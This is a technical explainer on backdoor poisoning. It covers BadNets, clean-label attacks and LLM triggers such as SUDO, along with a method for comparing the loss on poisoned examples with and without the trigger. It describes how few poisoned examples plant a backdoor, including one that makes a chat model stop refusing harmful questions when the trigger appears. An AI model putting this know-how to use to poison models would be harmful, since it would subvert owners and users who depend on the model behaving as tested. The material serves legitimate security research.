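# Training dynamics of backdoor learning: the loss on poisoned examples with and without the trigger

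## Backdoors, triggers and training loss

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a neural network give an answer an attacker chose in advance whenever a certain small pattern appears in the input. On all other inputs, the network behaves as its owner expects. Attackers usually plant the rule by data poisoning, which means adding doctored examples to the network's training data. NIST (2025), the United States standards agency, defines poisoning as any adversarial attack during the training stage, and uses "backdoor poisoning" for attacks that make a model misclassify inputs containing a particular pattern.

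Such attacks are possible because few people who train networks know where all their data came from. Language models learn from the public web, where anybody can publish a page, and large image collections contain material from many people. NIST lists some real poisonings, including attacks on a Microsoft chatbot and Gmail's spam filter, but its accounts mention no hidden pattern. In backdoor research, researchers have mostly attacked their own networks.

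### A picture and a document

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 50,000 training photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as bird, frog and horse. Suppose an attacker stamps a 3-by-3-pixel black-and-white pattern into one corner of a few photographs that do not show birds, and relabels them "bird". The pattern covers only 9 of each image's 1,024 pixels. A network trained on this collection still recognises frogs and horses, but it classifies a new photograph of a horse as a bird if the pattern is added. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, found that about 75 such images, 0.15% of the training set, made the attack very effective.

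Text models are poisoned in much the same way. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) built each poisoned document from up to 1,000 characters of ordinary prose, followed by a rare phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens (words or fragments of words). The phrase was the word SUDO in angle brackets, according to Anthropic, one of the institutions behind the work. Language models whose training data included 250 of these documents wrote normally until the phrase appeared, then produced gibberish. In a second experiment, the team fine-tuned a finished chat model on harmful questions, and it learned to refuse them unless they ended in the trigger words.

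The *trigger* is the pattern that the attacker adds, such as the corner patch or the odd phrase. The *target label* is the output that the attacker wants whenever the trigger is present. It can be an ordinary label, such as "bird", or, for a language model, whatever text the attacker wants after the phrase. A *poisoned example* is a training example that carries the trigger and the target label, and a *clean example* is one that the attacker has not changed.

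### The patch attack of 2017

The corner patch goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which NIST credits with the first backdoor poisoning attack. *BadNets* considers a customer who cannot afford to train a network and pays someone else to do it. The customer tests the finished network on examples held out from training and accepts it if the accuracy is good enough. A backdoored network passes this test because the held-out examples do not contain the trigger.

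Gu and colleagues started with handwritten digits. They copied a random share of the training images, added a bright pixel or a small bright pattern to the bottom right corner of each copy, changed its label, and trained an ordinary network on the originals and copies together. For the single pixel, they tried all 90 pairs of original digit and target label. The error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without the altered copies, and in some cases it was lower. On digits with the bright pixel, the network failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. The target label can also depend on the input. When each digit with the trigger was relabelled as the next digit up, the network gave that label in more than 99% of cases.

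The researchers then used American traffic signs, with a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower as the trigger, each about the size of a sticky note. All three networks classified more than 90% of the stop signs with triggers as speed-limit signs, with little or no loss of average accuracy on unmarked signs. The researchers also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

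### Two rates

The *poisoning rate* is the share of the whole training set that the attacker has poisoned, but papers calculate it in different ways. Tsipras and colleagues mostly give the share of a single class. Their "6%" of the bird images is 300 pictures, or 0.6% of the training set. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, divide the number of poisoned examples by the size of the original training set. By that measure, adding 5,000 poisoned copies to 50,000 images gives a rate of 10%, though the copies are only 9.1% of the enlarged set. The rates that Abad and colleagues collected from earlier papers on image attacks range from 0.5% to 50%, and a result at the top of that range is weak evidence of what an attacker who controls a handful of images could do.

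For language models, the number of poisoned documents may matter more than the poisoning rate. Souly and colleagues found that an attack with 250 poisoned documents worked about equally well on their smallest model, where the documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens, and on their largest, a 13-billion-parameter model, where they made up 0.00016%. The attack failed with 100 documents.

The *attack success rate* measures whether the backdoor works. Take held-out inputs that do not belong to the target class, add the trigger, and count how many receive the target label. In symbols, with $f$ for the network, $T$ for the operation that adds the trigger, $x$ for an input and $y$ for its true label, Tsipras and colleagues write

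$$\Pr\left[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}\right].$$

The condition on the right excludes images of real birds from the count, because the network could classify a patched bird as "bird" even if the patch had no effect.

### Wrong labels and right ones

Relabeling the horse "bird" is a *dirty-label attack*, in which the target label is wrong for the image or text. This is the most common kind, accounting for roughly three quarters of the 20 attacks that Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared in *BackdoorBench*. It works the same way in text, where the attackers in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) inserted trigger phrases and switched the labels in 3% of the examples.

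A person can see that something is wrong with such an example, and a fairly crude filter can detect some of them. Tsipras and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trustworthy images, then used it to score how well the labels fit in a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of which were poisoned. About 20 of the 300 images with the worst-fitting labels were poisoned, while a random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one on average.

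In a *clean-label attack*, which Tsipras and colleagues call label-consistent, the target label looks correct to a person. For example, the attacker puts the patch on pictures of birds and leaves the label unchanged. NIST instead calls an attack clean-label when the attacker has no control over the labels. The definitions differ when an attacker could change the labels but chooses not to, and this report uses the first one. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) shows both clean-label and dirty-label examples, with the name James Bond as the trigger and "positive" as the target label. The clean-label example is a cheerful greeting to James Bond. The dirty-label example is a film review that repeats the name James Bond and complains of a lack of energy and tension, but is still labelled "positive".

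### Cross-entropy and its scale

Training a network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower a *loss*, which measures how badly the network's output fits the label. At each step, stochastic gradient descent draws a few training examples at random, computes which change in the parameters would lower their loss fastest, and makes a small change in that direction.

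For classifiers and language models the loss is nearly always *cross-entropy*. A classifier gives a probability to every class, and lecture slides from UC Berkeley define the cross-entropy loss as the negative logarithm of the probability of the true class. In training, "true" simply means whatever label the example carries, and for a poisoned example that is the attacker's label. If the network gives that label the probability $p$, the loss is

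$$\ell = -\ln p.$$

A loss of 0.01 corresponds to a probability of 0.99 for the label, 0.69 to a probability of 0.5, 2.30 to 0.1 and 4.61 to 0.01. The loss has no upper limit. Below 0.69, the label has more than half of the probability, so the network must predict it. With ten classes, a network that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of 2.30, and above that value some other class must be more probable than the label. Between 0.69 and 2.30, the loss alone does not determine which class the network predicts.

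Because the loss scale is logarithmic, a difference between two losses corresponds to a ratio between two probabilities. A rise of 2.30 means the label has become ten times less probable, whether its probability started at 0.99 or 0.1.

For text, researchers usually average this loss over the tokens, using each actual next token as the label. Souly and colleagues used random gibberish in their poisoned documents, so even a model that has learned the backdoor perfectly has a high loss on the gibberish, because it cannot predict random tokens. The loss has no such lower limit when the target is a fixed answer, such as "positive" or "bird".

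Cross-entropy also determines how strongly an example acts on the network. The gradient with respect to the label's score (the raw number that the network turns into a probability) has size $1 - p$, where $p$ is the label's probability. It therefore shrinks from 0.99 to 0.01 as the label's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.99. This largely explains why the simplest clean-label attack fails. Tsipras and colleagues put the patch on correctly labelled images and changed nothing else. Even with 1,250 images, a quarter of the target class, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. The network can recognise a bird without the patch, and once it does, the patched picture's gradient is so small that it hardly pushes the network to connect the patch with the label. When the researchers first altered the pictures slightly, so that the content was harder to recognise but the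 label still looked right, 75 images were enough to pass 50% on half of the classes.

### What a low loss leaves open

When the loss on a patched picture labelled "bird" falls to 0.01, the network gives "bird" a probability of 0.99 on that picture. The same low loss can have different causes. The network may be responding to the patch, as the attacker intends. If the picture really shows a bird, the network may be responding to the bird and ignoring the patch. Or it may have memorised this one picture, perhaps from an odd detail in the background, and learned nothing that carries over to other pictures.

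Memorisation is a plausible explanation for low training loss on poisoned examples. NIST cites work showing that neural networks can memorise randomly selected datasets, and Tsipras and colleagues note that a flexible enough model can fit outliers without getting worse on clean data. A mislabelled horse is such an outlier. In a dirty-label attack, the image's content conflicts with the target label, which leaves the trigger and memorisation as explanations. In a clean-label attack, the content, the trigger and memorisation could each explain the low loss, alone or together.

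The ordinary training curve doesn't show whether the network has learned the poisoned examples, because it averages the loss over all training examples. Suppose 75 of 50,000 images are poisoned, and the network gets them all badly wrong, with a loss of 4.61 on each, while the loss on each of the others is 0.01. The average loss is then 0.017. If the network learns the poisoned images as well as the others, the average drops to 0.01, a change that could easily be mistaken for noise. Plotting the poisoned examples separately makes the change visible, but a low loss on them still has the same three possible explanations.

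The attack success rate measures whether the trigger works on new inputs. A high rate rules out the possibility that the network has only memorised the poisoned images. It does not show what the network relies on when it classifies those images, some of which it may recognise without the patch. The network can come to rely on the trigger alone. When Tsipras and colleagues poisoned all 5,000 training images of a class, the network misclassified every ordinary test image of that class. This failure could not be seen in the training loss, because every training image of the class carried the patch.

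A more direct test is to remove only the trigger from the same example and score the result against the same target label. The network never trains on this *trigger-removed input*. If the loss is 0.01 with the patch and 4.61 without it, removing the nine-pixel patch has cut the probability of "bird" from 0.99 to 0.01. If the loss stays at 0.01, the network's prediction for this picture did not depend on the patch. The *trigger gap* is the loss without the trigger minus the loss with it, both measured at the same point in training. In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues compared the two losses over a whole training run for their clean-label attack.

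Comparing the loss on poisoned examples with and without the trigger requires a trigger that can be removed. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) used 50 poisoned examples to make a sentiment classifier favour "positive" whenever a text mentioned James Bond. None of those examples contains the name, so there is no trigger to remove for the comparison.

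## How to record the loss with and without the trigger

The comparison needs two versions of every poisoned example that differ only in the trigger, both saved before training starts, while the unpatched picture is still available. It also needs a record of each example's index in the training set, target label and true label. BackdoorBench, a collection of attack and defence code by Wu and colleagues, handles part of this by picking the indexes to poison and keeping the poisoned pictures in memory or on disk. Subtracting one version from the other catches most mistakes. With the nine-pixel patch, the two versions of a colour picture should differ in at most 27 numbers, nine for each colour channel.

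The loss without the trigger also depends on whether the unpatched original is still in the training set. In the attack that *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) defines, the poisoned picture replaces the original. Gu and colleagues instead added altered copies and kept the originals. With their method, the network is also trained on the unpatched horse with the label "horse", which lowers the probability of "bird" on a picture that should be new to it. That alone raises the loss without the trigger and widens the trigger gap. It is best to either remove those originals or report that they stayed in.

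Then train as usual, pausing at fixed *checkpoints*. A checkpoint is the network's parameters saved at one moment of training. At each one, hold the parameters still and score five sets of inputs:

```
Before training
  for each poisoned example i:
    save i, with_trigger[i], without_trigger[i], target, true_label[i]
  choose clean_mixed and clean_target from the clean training examples
  make held_out: test inputs from other classes, trigger added

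At each checkpoint
  save the parameters
  evaluation mode on; gradients and augmentation off
  for each poisoned example i:
    loss_with[i]    = loss(with_trigger[i], target)
    loss_without[i] = loss(without_trigger[i], target)
    loss_true[i]    = loss(without_trigger[i], true_label[i])  # dirty-label
    gap[i]          = loss_without[i] - loss_with[i]
  score clean_mixed and clean_target against their own labels
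  score held_out against target
  keep every loss and every predicted class
  training mode on; continue
```

*Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) gives pseudocode for a similar routine, used as a defence. At the end of each epoch (one pass through the training set), the program records the loss on every training example without changing the parameters. It records the loss on poisoned pictures only with their triggers, since a defender doesn't know which pictures have them. A researcher who planted the trigger can also record the loss without it.

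### The gap as a ratio of probabilities

Write $p_{\text{with}}$ for the probability that the network gives the target label when the trigger is present, and $p_{\text{without}}$ for the probability it gives the same label once the trigger is gone. The trigger gap is

$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}} = -\ln p_{\text{without}} + \ln p_{\text{with}} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{with}}}{p_{\text{without}}}.$$

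Suppose the network gives "bird" a probability of 0.98 on the patched picture and 0.05 on the unpatched one. The losses are 0.02 and 3.00, so the gap is 2.98. This equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities, which is 19.6. A negative gap means that "bird" was more probable without the patch.

The gap depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so it doesn't show how large they are. Probabilities of 0.0098 and 0.0005 also give a gap of 2.98, even though the network predicts some other class both times. The pseudocode therefore keeps both losses and the predicted classes as well as the gap.

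Cross-entropy functions in most software return the average over a batch unless the user asks for one value per example. The separate values are needed to compute the median gap between the losses with and without the trigger, because it can differ from the difference between the two median losses. Averages are enough for plotting the mean gap, which equals the difference between the two average losses. For example, if three examples have losses of 0.1, 1 and 2 with the trigger and 3.1, 1 and 5 without it, the median losses differ by 2.1, but the gaps are 3, 0 and 3, so the median gap is 3.

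### Which inputs to compare

A high loss against "bird" on the unpatched horse may mean that the network classifies the picture as a horse, or that it spreads its probability over several classes. Computing the loss against "horse" as well distinguishes the two cases. This needs no extra run of the network, because one run gives the probabilities of all ten classes. In a clean-label attack the target label is the true label, so the two losses are the same.

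Wu and colleagues also score against the true label, but they leave the trigger in. Their "robust accuracy" is the share of triggered test inputs that the network still assigns to the original class. A network gives one answer per input, so robust accuracy and attack success rate can't add up to more than 1. A low robust accuracy shows that the trigger overrides the rest of the input, but not whether the network would have classified the input correctly without the trigger.

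The loss on clean training examples is a baseline for judging the loss on poisoned ones. A loss of 0.01 on the poisoned pictures means little if the network has a loss of 0.01 on nearly everything. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) reports that after training on a whole poisoned dataset, most of the examples with low loss were poisoned, but some clean ones had a loss about as low. Plotting the clean loss at every checkpoint is therefore better than picking a cutoff in advance. The clean set should be drawn once at random and kept for the whole run, because otherwise part of the change in loss between checkpoints comes from the change of pictures. Alex and colleagues tracked 250 examples that they knew to be clean.

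A second clean set should come from the target class alone. If birds are harder to learn than ships, comparing poisoned birds with the average of all classes confuses the difficulty of birds with the effect of the patch. This matters most in a clean-label attack, where every poisoned picture shows a bird.

The predicted classes for the held-out inputs give the attack success rate at the same checkpoint. Alex and colleagues use every test image outside the target class, which is 9,000 images for CIFAR-10.

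The trigger added to held-out pictures should be the one used in training, at the same strength. Tsipras and colleagues trained some networks on a faint version of the patch, then tested them with both the faint patch and the full black-and-white one. Wherever the faint patch had a success rate above 20%, the full patch had a rate of nearly 100%. Both rates are worth recording, but only the rate for the faint patch should be compared with a loss curve from pictures with the faint patch.

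### Taking the trigger out

Putting the original nine pixels back removes a patch. Restoring the stored picture is safer than undoing a trigger by arithmetic. For example, Tsipras and colleagues made the faint patch by adding a fixed amount, such as 16, to some pixel values and subtracting it from others, then clipping the result to the range from 0 to 255. A pixel that started at 250 becomes 255, and subtracting 16 then gives 239 instead of 250.

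A blended trigger covers the whole picture. In the version that Alex and colleagues use, the attacker mixes a pattern $t$ into the picture $x$ in a small proportion $\alpha$:

$$x_{\text{attacked}} = \alpha t + (1-\alpha)x.$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.075 for a pattern of random noise and to 0.025 for a pattern of dimples. Anyone who knows the pattern and the proportion can solve for $x$:

$$x = \frac{x_{\text{attacked}} - \alpha t}{1-\alpha}.$$

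If the attacker rounded the result to whole pixel values, each pixel in the recovered picture is off by at most 0.54 on a scale of 0 to 255 when $\alpha$ is 0.075, which is small enough to ignore.

Warping is harder to reverse. WaNet, one of the attacks in BackdoorBench, bends the whole picture too slightly for a person to notice. Bending it back doesn't restore the original, because each resampling averages neighbouring pixels and blurs fine detail. The network could respond to that blur, so a copy of the original has to be stored. Attacks that generate a different trigger for every picture also require stored originals, because they have no single pattern to subtract.

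The simplest way to remove a trigger phrase from text is to delete it wherever it occurs. This works well when the attacker inserted the phrase between passages, as Souly and colleagues did with SUDO, because the ordinary prose before it and the gibberish after it stay unchanged. It works less well when the trigger is a name. Deleting the name from a greeting to James Bond leaves a broken sentence, which may itself affect the loss. Substituting another person's name keeps the sentence grammatical, but the new name has its own associations, so it makes sense to try several.

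For their clean-label attack, Tsipras and colleagues altered each picture before adding the patch, so there are three versions of the bird: the original photograph, the altered photograph, and the altered photograph with the patch. The trigger-removed input is the altered photograph. Using the original instead removes both the patch and the alteration, and because the original bird is easier to recognise, the loss without the trigger comes out too low and the gap too small. This mistake is easy to make because the alteration is hard to see. The square root of the sum of squared pixel changes was at most 300, which is about 5 out of 255 per value if spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture.

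Sometimes only the patched pictures were saved. If they came from a public collection such as CIFAR-10, you can usually find each original by searching for the picture that matches in the 1,015 pixels outside the patch. This does not help with an altered clean-label picture, because the original lacks the alterations and is therefore the wrong version.

If that isn't possible, the patch can be painted over. Reasonable fills include a flat colour, a copy of the neighbouring pixels, or the same corner of a random clean picture, but the network may respond to any of them as a new patch. To check for this, the same fill can be added to clean pictures and the loss measured against their own labels. If the loss hardly changes, the fill is probably harmless. If it rises, the fill is disturbing the network and may account for some of the apparent trigger gap. Results that change a lot from one fill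 to another are not very reliable.

### Evaluation mode

Many networks compute their output differently in training mode and evaluation mode, and the software can switch between the two. One reason is dropout, which sets randomly chosen internal values to zero in training mode. Two runs on the same picture then give different losses, even though the trigger was neither added nor removed. In evaluation mode dropout does nothing.

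Batch normalisation can distort the recorded loss in a subtler way. It shifts and rescales each channel of the network's internal values to a standard mean and spread. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.batchnorm* takes the mean and spread from the current batch in training mode and from stored running estimates in evaluation mode. In training mode, the loss on one picture therefore depends on the other pictures in its batch. This is especially a problem when every picture in a scoring batch is poisoned, because they all have the patch and subtracting the batch's mean removes part of the response that the patch produces.

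Scoring in training mode also changes the network. By default, each batch updates the running estimates by the rule

$$\text{new estimate} = 0.9 \times \text{old estimate} + 0.1 \times \text{batch value}.$$

After ten scoring batches, the earlier values carry only 35% of the weight in the estimates. The parameters haven't changed, but the network now produces different outputs in evaluation mode.

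Switching off gradients does not solve this, because it leaves dropout and batch normalisation unchanged, according to PyTorch's documentation. Evaluation mode changes those layers but does not affect gradient calculation, according to a reply in the forum thread *'model.eval()' vs 'with torch.no_grad()'*. The measurement should therefore use both, and the model should return to training mode afterwards.

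Evaluation mode has one weakness at the very start of a run, when the running estimates still depend on their arbitrary starting values, a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. These values still have a weight of 12% after 20 training steps but almost none after 100, so a first checkpoint at step 100 is safe.

### Augmentation

Augmentation, which randomly crops, shifts or mirrors the training pictures, should be off during scoring. If it stays on, a random crop can cut the patch out of the version that is supposed to have it, so that neither version has the patch. This shrinks the gap in loss between the two versions, even if the network depends entirely on the patch.

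Augmentation can easily damage a small patch in a corner. If it shifts each picture by up to two pixels in each direction, only 9 of the 25 possible shifts leave a 3-by-3 patch whole. With shifts of up to four pixels, 32 of the 81 possible shifts remove the patch completely. In experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, crops of two pixels and random mirroring made the one-corner patch almost useless. Repeating the patch in all four corners fixed this, and the attack then worked better with augmentation than without.

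Augmentation during training can thus affect the curves even when the scoring is correct. For the small patch of *BadNets*, Wu and colleagues found that the loss on poisoned examples fell more slowly than the loss on clean ones. They suggest that the patch doesn't survive augmentation, and in an earlier version of their paper they suspected that the transformations cut it off. This explanation fits the arithmetic above, but they proposed it after seeing the result. Augmentation can also affect the trigger gap. When a crop removes the whole patch, the network trains on an unpatched horse labelled "bird". If it memorises that picture, the loss on the trigger-removed input falls.

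Alex and colleagues avoid the problem by training without augmentation during the 30 epochs in which they track losses on CIFAR-10. This gives cleaner curves, but they describe a network trained differently from the final one, because the team turned cropping and mirroring back on for the final training. To study an ordinary training run, it is better to leave augmentation on during training and turn it off only when computing the losses to record. Anyone who wants to see the effect of cropping should apply the same random crop to both versions of a picture and average the losses over several crops.

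### Why the training log won't do

The loss that training software prints can differ from the loss measured afterwards on the same data, so it is a poor record of the loss on poisoned examples. In *evaluating on training data gives different loss*, mgilson (2017) asked a statistics forum why the two differed so much at the end of an epoch. The answer quoted the documentation of Keras, a software library. The printed loss is an average over batches, taken while the network is still changing, so the early batches usually raise the average. Dropout and any penalty on large parameters are also active in training and switched off in testing.

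Comparing a loss logged during training with one computed at the end of the epoch gives the wrong trigger gap, because the model changes in between. In an epoch of 1,000 steps, the log may hold a poisoned picture's loss from step 10, while its unpatched version, which never appears in training, is scored at step 1,000. The difference between the two then includes 990 steps of learning. Early in training, when losses fall quickly, the logged loss is too high, so the measured gap is too small and can even be negative.

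### Checkpoints and cost

Many backdoors take hold within the first few epochs. *Anti-Backdoor Learning (2021)* followed nine attacks and found that for six of them, the average loss on the poisoned examples was almost zero after two epochs. Tsipras and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps of 50 images each, or 100 epochs of 1,000 steps. With a checkpoint every 5,000 steps, a backdoor that forms in two epochs, or 2,000 steps, would already be complete by the first checkpoint.

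A workable schedule for a run of that length is a checkpoint every 100 steps for the first two epochs, every 500 steps up to the tenth epoch, and one per epoch after that, 126 in all. In runs with several attacks at once, Alex and colleagues saw jumps in the training loss and discarded any epoch whose average loss was more than twice the average of the last three accepted epochs. For a record of the training run, it is better to keep the checkpoints from these epochs and mark them.

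Scoring takes much less compute than training. Scoring a picture takes one forward pass, and calculating gradients during training takes roughly as much compute as two more. Training on 5 million pictures therefore takes about as much compute as 15 million forward passes. If the attack uses 300 poisoned pictures, each checkpoint takes 600 forward passes to score them with and without the trigger, 500 for two clean sets of 250, and 9,000 for the held-out images. Over 126 checkpoints, this comes to 1.27 million forward passes, or 8.5% of the training compute. Most of these are for the held-out images, and using 1,000 of those instead of 9,000 reduces the share to 1.8%. A defender who has to score all 50,000 training pictures after every epoch needs about a third as much compute as the training itself.

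## The 2019 experiment that compared the two losses

Tsipras and colleagues measured the loss with and without the trigger to test their explanation for why their plain clean-label attack had failed. They already believed that the images were too easy to recognise without the trigger. If so, making the images harder to recognise should make the network rely more on the trigger, and the network should then be unable to classify them once the trigger is removed.

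### Harder pictures

The team made the pictures harder to classify in two ways. The first used an image-generating network to blend each picture slightly towards another class. The second searched for small pixel changes that raised the loss of a separately trained classifier as much as possible. Such changes tend to mislead other networks too, so the attacker doesn't need access to the victim's network.

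Larger pixel changes gave stronger attacks. In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, an earlier version of the same paper, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry report results for 75 poisoned pictures of airplanes. Without these changes, the attack success rate was close to zero. With changes two or four times as large as those the team chose, it was over 70%. The team chose the smaller size because the larger ones visibly distorted the pictures or occasionally made the label look wrong. The success rate rose as the poisoned pictures became harder to classify, which fits the explanation. But it was measured on new pictures after training, so it doesn't show how the network classified the poisoned pictures while it was learning them.

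### The training run

For the main loss figure, the target class was "automobile". Tsipras and colleagues used the search procedure to alter 300 of the 5,000 car pictures (the 300 were 0.6% of the training set) and added the patch to them. They left the other 4,700 unchanged, so the network had plenty of ordinary cars to learn from.

The model was a small residual network, a standard design for image classification in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. Each poisoned car image appeared about 100 times over the 100,000 training steps, and only about a quarter of the batches contained any.

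The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the parameters, started at 0.1. The team cut it to 0.01 after 40,000 steps and to 0.001 after 60,000. Training losses often fall abruptly when the learning rate drops, so a bend in the loss curves at either step is more likely to come from the schedule than from the backdoor.

The figure plots the median loss on the poisoned car images during training, with and without the patch. It also shows the interquartile range (the middle half of the values) around each median. The average training loss serves as a baseline. An appendix repeats the plot for the other nine target classes.

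### A low loss that needed the patch

Throughout training, the loss on the poisoned cars was similar to the loss on clean pictures, and often much lower, when the patch was present, but it stayed high without the patch. Tsipras and colleagues concluded that the network relied heavily on the patch to classify the poisoned cars. They report the same high loss without the patch for the other target classes.

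They don't give a number for "high" in the text, but they write that the network misclassified the pictures without the patch, so the loss on each misclassified picture was at least 0.69.

The loss on the altered cars without the patch never came down during training. This is more informative than a high loss at the start, which was to be expected because the team had altered the pictures to make them hard to classify. The network trained on each altered car about 100 times, with the correct label, and networks can memorise much odder pictures than these. If it had memorised the cars themselves, it should still have recognised them without the patch, since nearly all of the picture stays the same.

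The likely reason this didn't happen is the same shrinking gradient that makes the plain clean-label attack fail, except that here it helps the patch. Once the patch alone makes "automobile" nearly certain, the gradient is too small for the network to learn much from the car underneath.

The attack had no apparent effect on accuracy on ordinary test pictures, which was 87% for networks trained without augmentation and 92% for those trained with it. The network could classify ordinary cars, but it failed on these altered cars when the patch was missing.

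### Poisoning the whole class

All 300 cars have both the alteration and the patch, so the loss alone can't show what the network would do with an unaltered car. The runs that poisoned every training picture of the target class help answer this, because the test pictures that the network then misclassified were ordinary photographs. Turner and colleagues reported that overall test accuracy fell by up to 10 percentage points, the most that errors on one class in ten can cause.

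In those runs, nothing in training prevented the network from relying on the patch alone to identify cars. When only 300 cars were poisoned, the 4,700 untouched ones did prevent this. The full-poisoning result therefore shows how far dependence on the patch can go, but it is weak evidence about the run in the loss figure, where the network could still recognise ordinary cars.

### The noise test

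Pictures blended towards another class were also hard to classify, yet they produced weaker backdoors than pictures altered by the search procedure, so difficulty alone doesn't make an attack effective. Tsipras and colleagues suspected that blending left the pictures blurry, with few distinct features of any class. A network can label a blurry picture correctly even if it connects the patch only weakly with the target class, because nothing else in the picture points to a different label. At test time, that weak connection can't outweigh the features of a clear picture of a horse.

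To test this, they added random noise to pictures of dogs before adding the patch. The standard deviations listed in the earlier version double from 1 to 256, on pixel values from 0 to 255. A little noise made the attack more effective, but a lot ruined it. This fits their account, since light noise makes a dog harder to recognise but leaves most of its features in place, whereas noise at the top of the range obscures almost all of them.

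The test also complicates the reading of the loss figure, because a large trigger gap may not mean that the attack works. A network can hardly recognise a dog under heavy noise, so it probably needs the patch to label the picture, and removing the patch would probably raise the loss a great deal. Yet the attack fails on new pictures. The team didn't publish the paired losses for the noisy pictures, so the large rise in loss is an inference, but the possibility is a good reason to plot the attack success rate beside the trigger gap.

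Turner's 2019 MIT thesis, *Exploring the landscape of backdoor attacks on deep neural network models*, also from the same group, proposed a defensive training method that keeps a network from relying heavily on features found in only a few examples. In experiments, the method protected against the backdoor but moderately reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures. One would expect this protection if the patch works as a strong shortcut learned from a few hundred pictures, though the experiments don't test the loss curves directly.

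### Medians beside an average

The loss figure's comparison of poisoned cars with and without the patch is fair because it uses the same 300 cars and the same statistic. The comparison with clean pictures is less reliable because it uses the median loss for the poisoned cars but the average loss for the clean pictures. A few badly classified pictures can raise an average without changing the median, so the poisoned cars could appear to have a lower loss even if a typical clean picture had a loss just as low.

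The choice of clean pictures also makes the comparison less certain. Tsipras and colleagues describe the baseline as the average training loss, which suggests that it covers all ten classes, some of them harder than cars. The median loss on the 4,700 untouched cars would have been a better baseline. The figure supports the claim that the network fitted the poisoned cars well, but only weakly supports the claim that it fitted them better than clean pictures.

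The interquartile ranges show the spread of the middle half of the losses, but about 75 of the 300 cars lie above each range and about 75 below it. Several dozen cars could have been easy to recognise without the patch, and this might not show up in the medians or the ranges. If the two ranges don't overlap, at least half of the cars must have had a higher loss without the patch, because at most a quarter can lie above the patched range and at most a quarter below the unpatched range. Saying more would require the difference in loss for each car.

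Tsipras and colleagues don't report how many times they repeated each run, whether they smoothed the curves, how many pictures each point represents, or whether they used augmentation for this figure. Their basic attack experiments used the fully visible patch without augmentation, so the loss figure probably does too. The earlier version has no paired-loss figure, so these details can't be checked there. The lack of repeated runs matters less than it might, because each target class needs its own network, and the high loss without the patch appeared in all ten networks shown across the main figure and the appendix.

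### Two missing comparisons

If this explanation is right, the two losses should have stayed close together in the failed attack, because the cars were unaltered and the network should have recognised them with or without the patch. Tsipras and colleagues could have tested this with the same measurement, but they published success rates for that attack and no paired losses. The success rates make the prediction plausible, but without the loss curves there is no direct evidence that the gap opened because the pictures were harder.

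Training on the altered cars without the patch would also help, but the paper has no such run. If their loss fell over the 100 epochs, the network was capable of learning them, and the patch must have kept it from doing so in the original run. If their loss stayed high, the alteration alone could explain the high curve. The first outcome seems much more likely because networks memorise so easily.

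### What the released code records

Turner, Tsipras and Madry's *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks code* (2019) can be used to repeat the experiment. It correctly handles the most delicate step, which is removing the patch while keeping the alteration underneath. It also replaces the original images with the poisoned ones instead of adding copies.

The logging is less reliable. Every 100 steps, the program scores one batch of 50 poisoned pictures with the patch and one batch without it, both in training mode. A normal training batch rarely contains more than one poisoned car, but these batches contain only poisoned cars, so batch normalisation probably raises the loss with the patch and makes the gap between the two losses too small. Every 1,000 steps, the program also runs a check in evaluation mode, but it scores the poisoned pictures separately only without the patch. With the patch, they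 are scored only as a small part of the whole training set.

The logged losses are also too small. The program averages the loss over the batch and then divides by the batch size again, so a true loss of 3.00 appears in the training log as 0.06. A comment in the code notes that the division is wrong. A similar mistake makes the losses in the evaluation log too small by a factor of 200 instead of 50. The curves within each log are still in the right order, but losses can't be compared between the two logs.

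These faults may not affect the published figure. The program computes no medians or quartiles, and nothing in the release connects its logs to the figure. The program does save histograms of the probability that the network gives each label, and the figure's medians could have come from those, because the median loss is the negative logarithm of the median probability.

By default, the program poisons every airplane, so a rerun has to change the target class to "automobile" and the poisoned share of that class to 0.06. The program saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps but keeps only the last three, so the early part of training can't be rescored. Keeping more checkpoints and saving them more often at the start would let researchers score both versions of all 300 cars in evaluation mode.

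## What a gap between the two losses shows

In the 2019 experiment, the loss was low with the trigger and high without it. That is one of several possible patterns. This table lists four of them with their attack success rates, using invented values for a network with ten classes.

| Loss with trigger | Loss without trigger | Attack success rate | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3.0 | 95% | The network depends on the trigger, and the trigger works on new inputs |
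| 0.02 | 0.05 | 5% | The content of the picture, or memory of it, is enough without the trigger |
| 0.02 | 3.0 | 5% | The network depends on the trigger together with these particular pictures |
| 2.8 | 3.0 | 5% | The network has not learned the poisoned examples |

An attack success rate of 5% is close to no effect. If a network with 92% accuracy spreads its errors evenly, it classifies about 0.9% of the other classes' pictures as "bird" without any patch.

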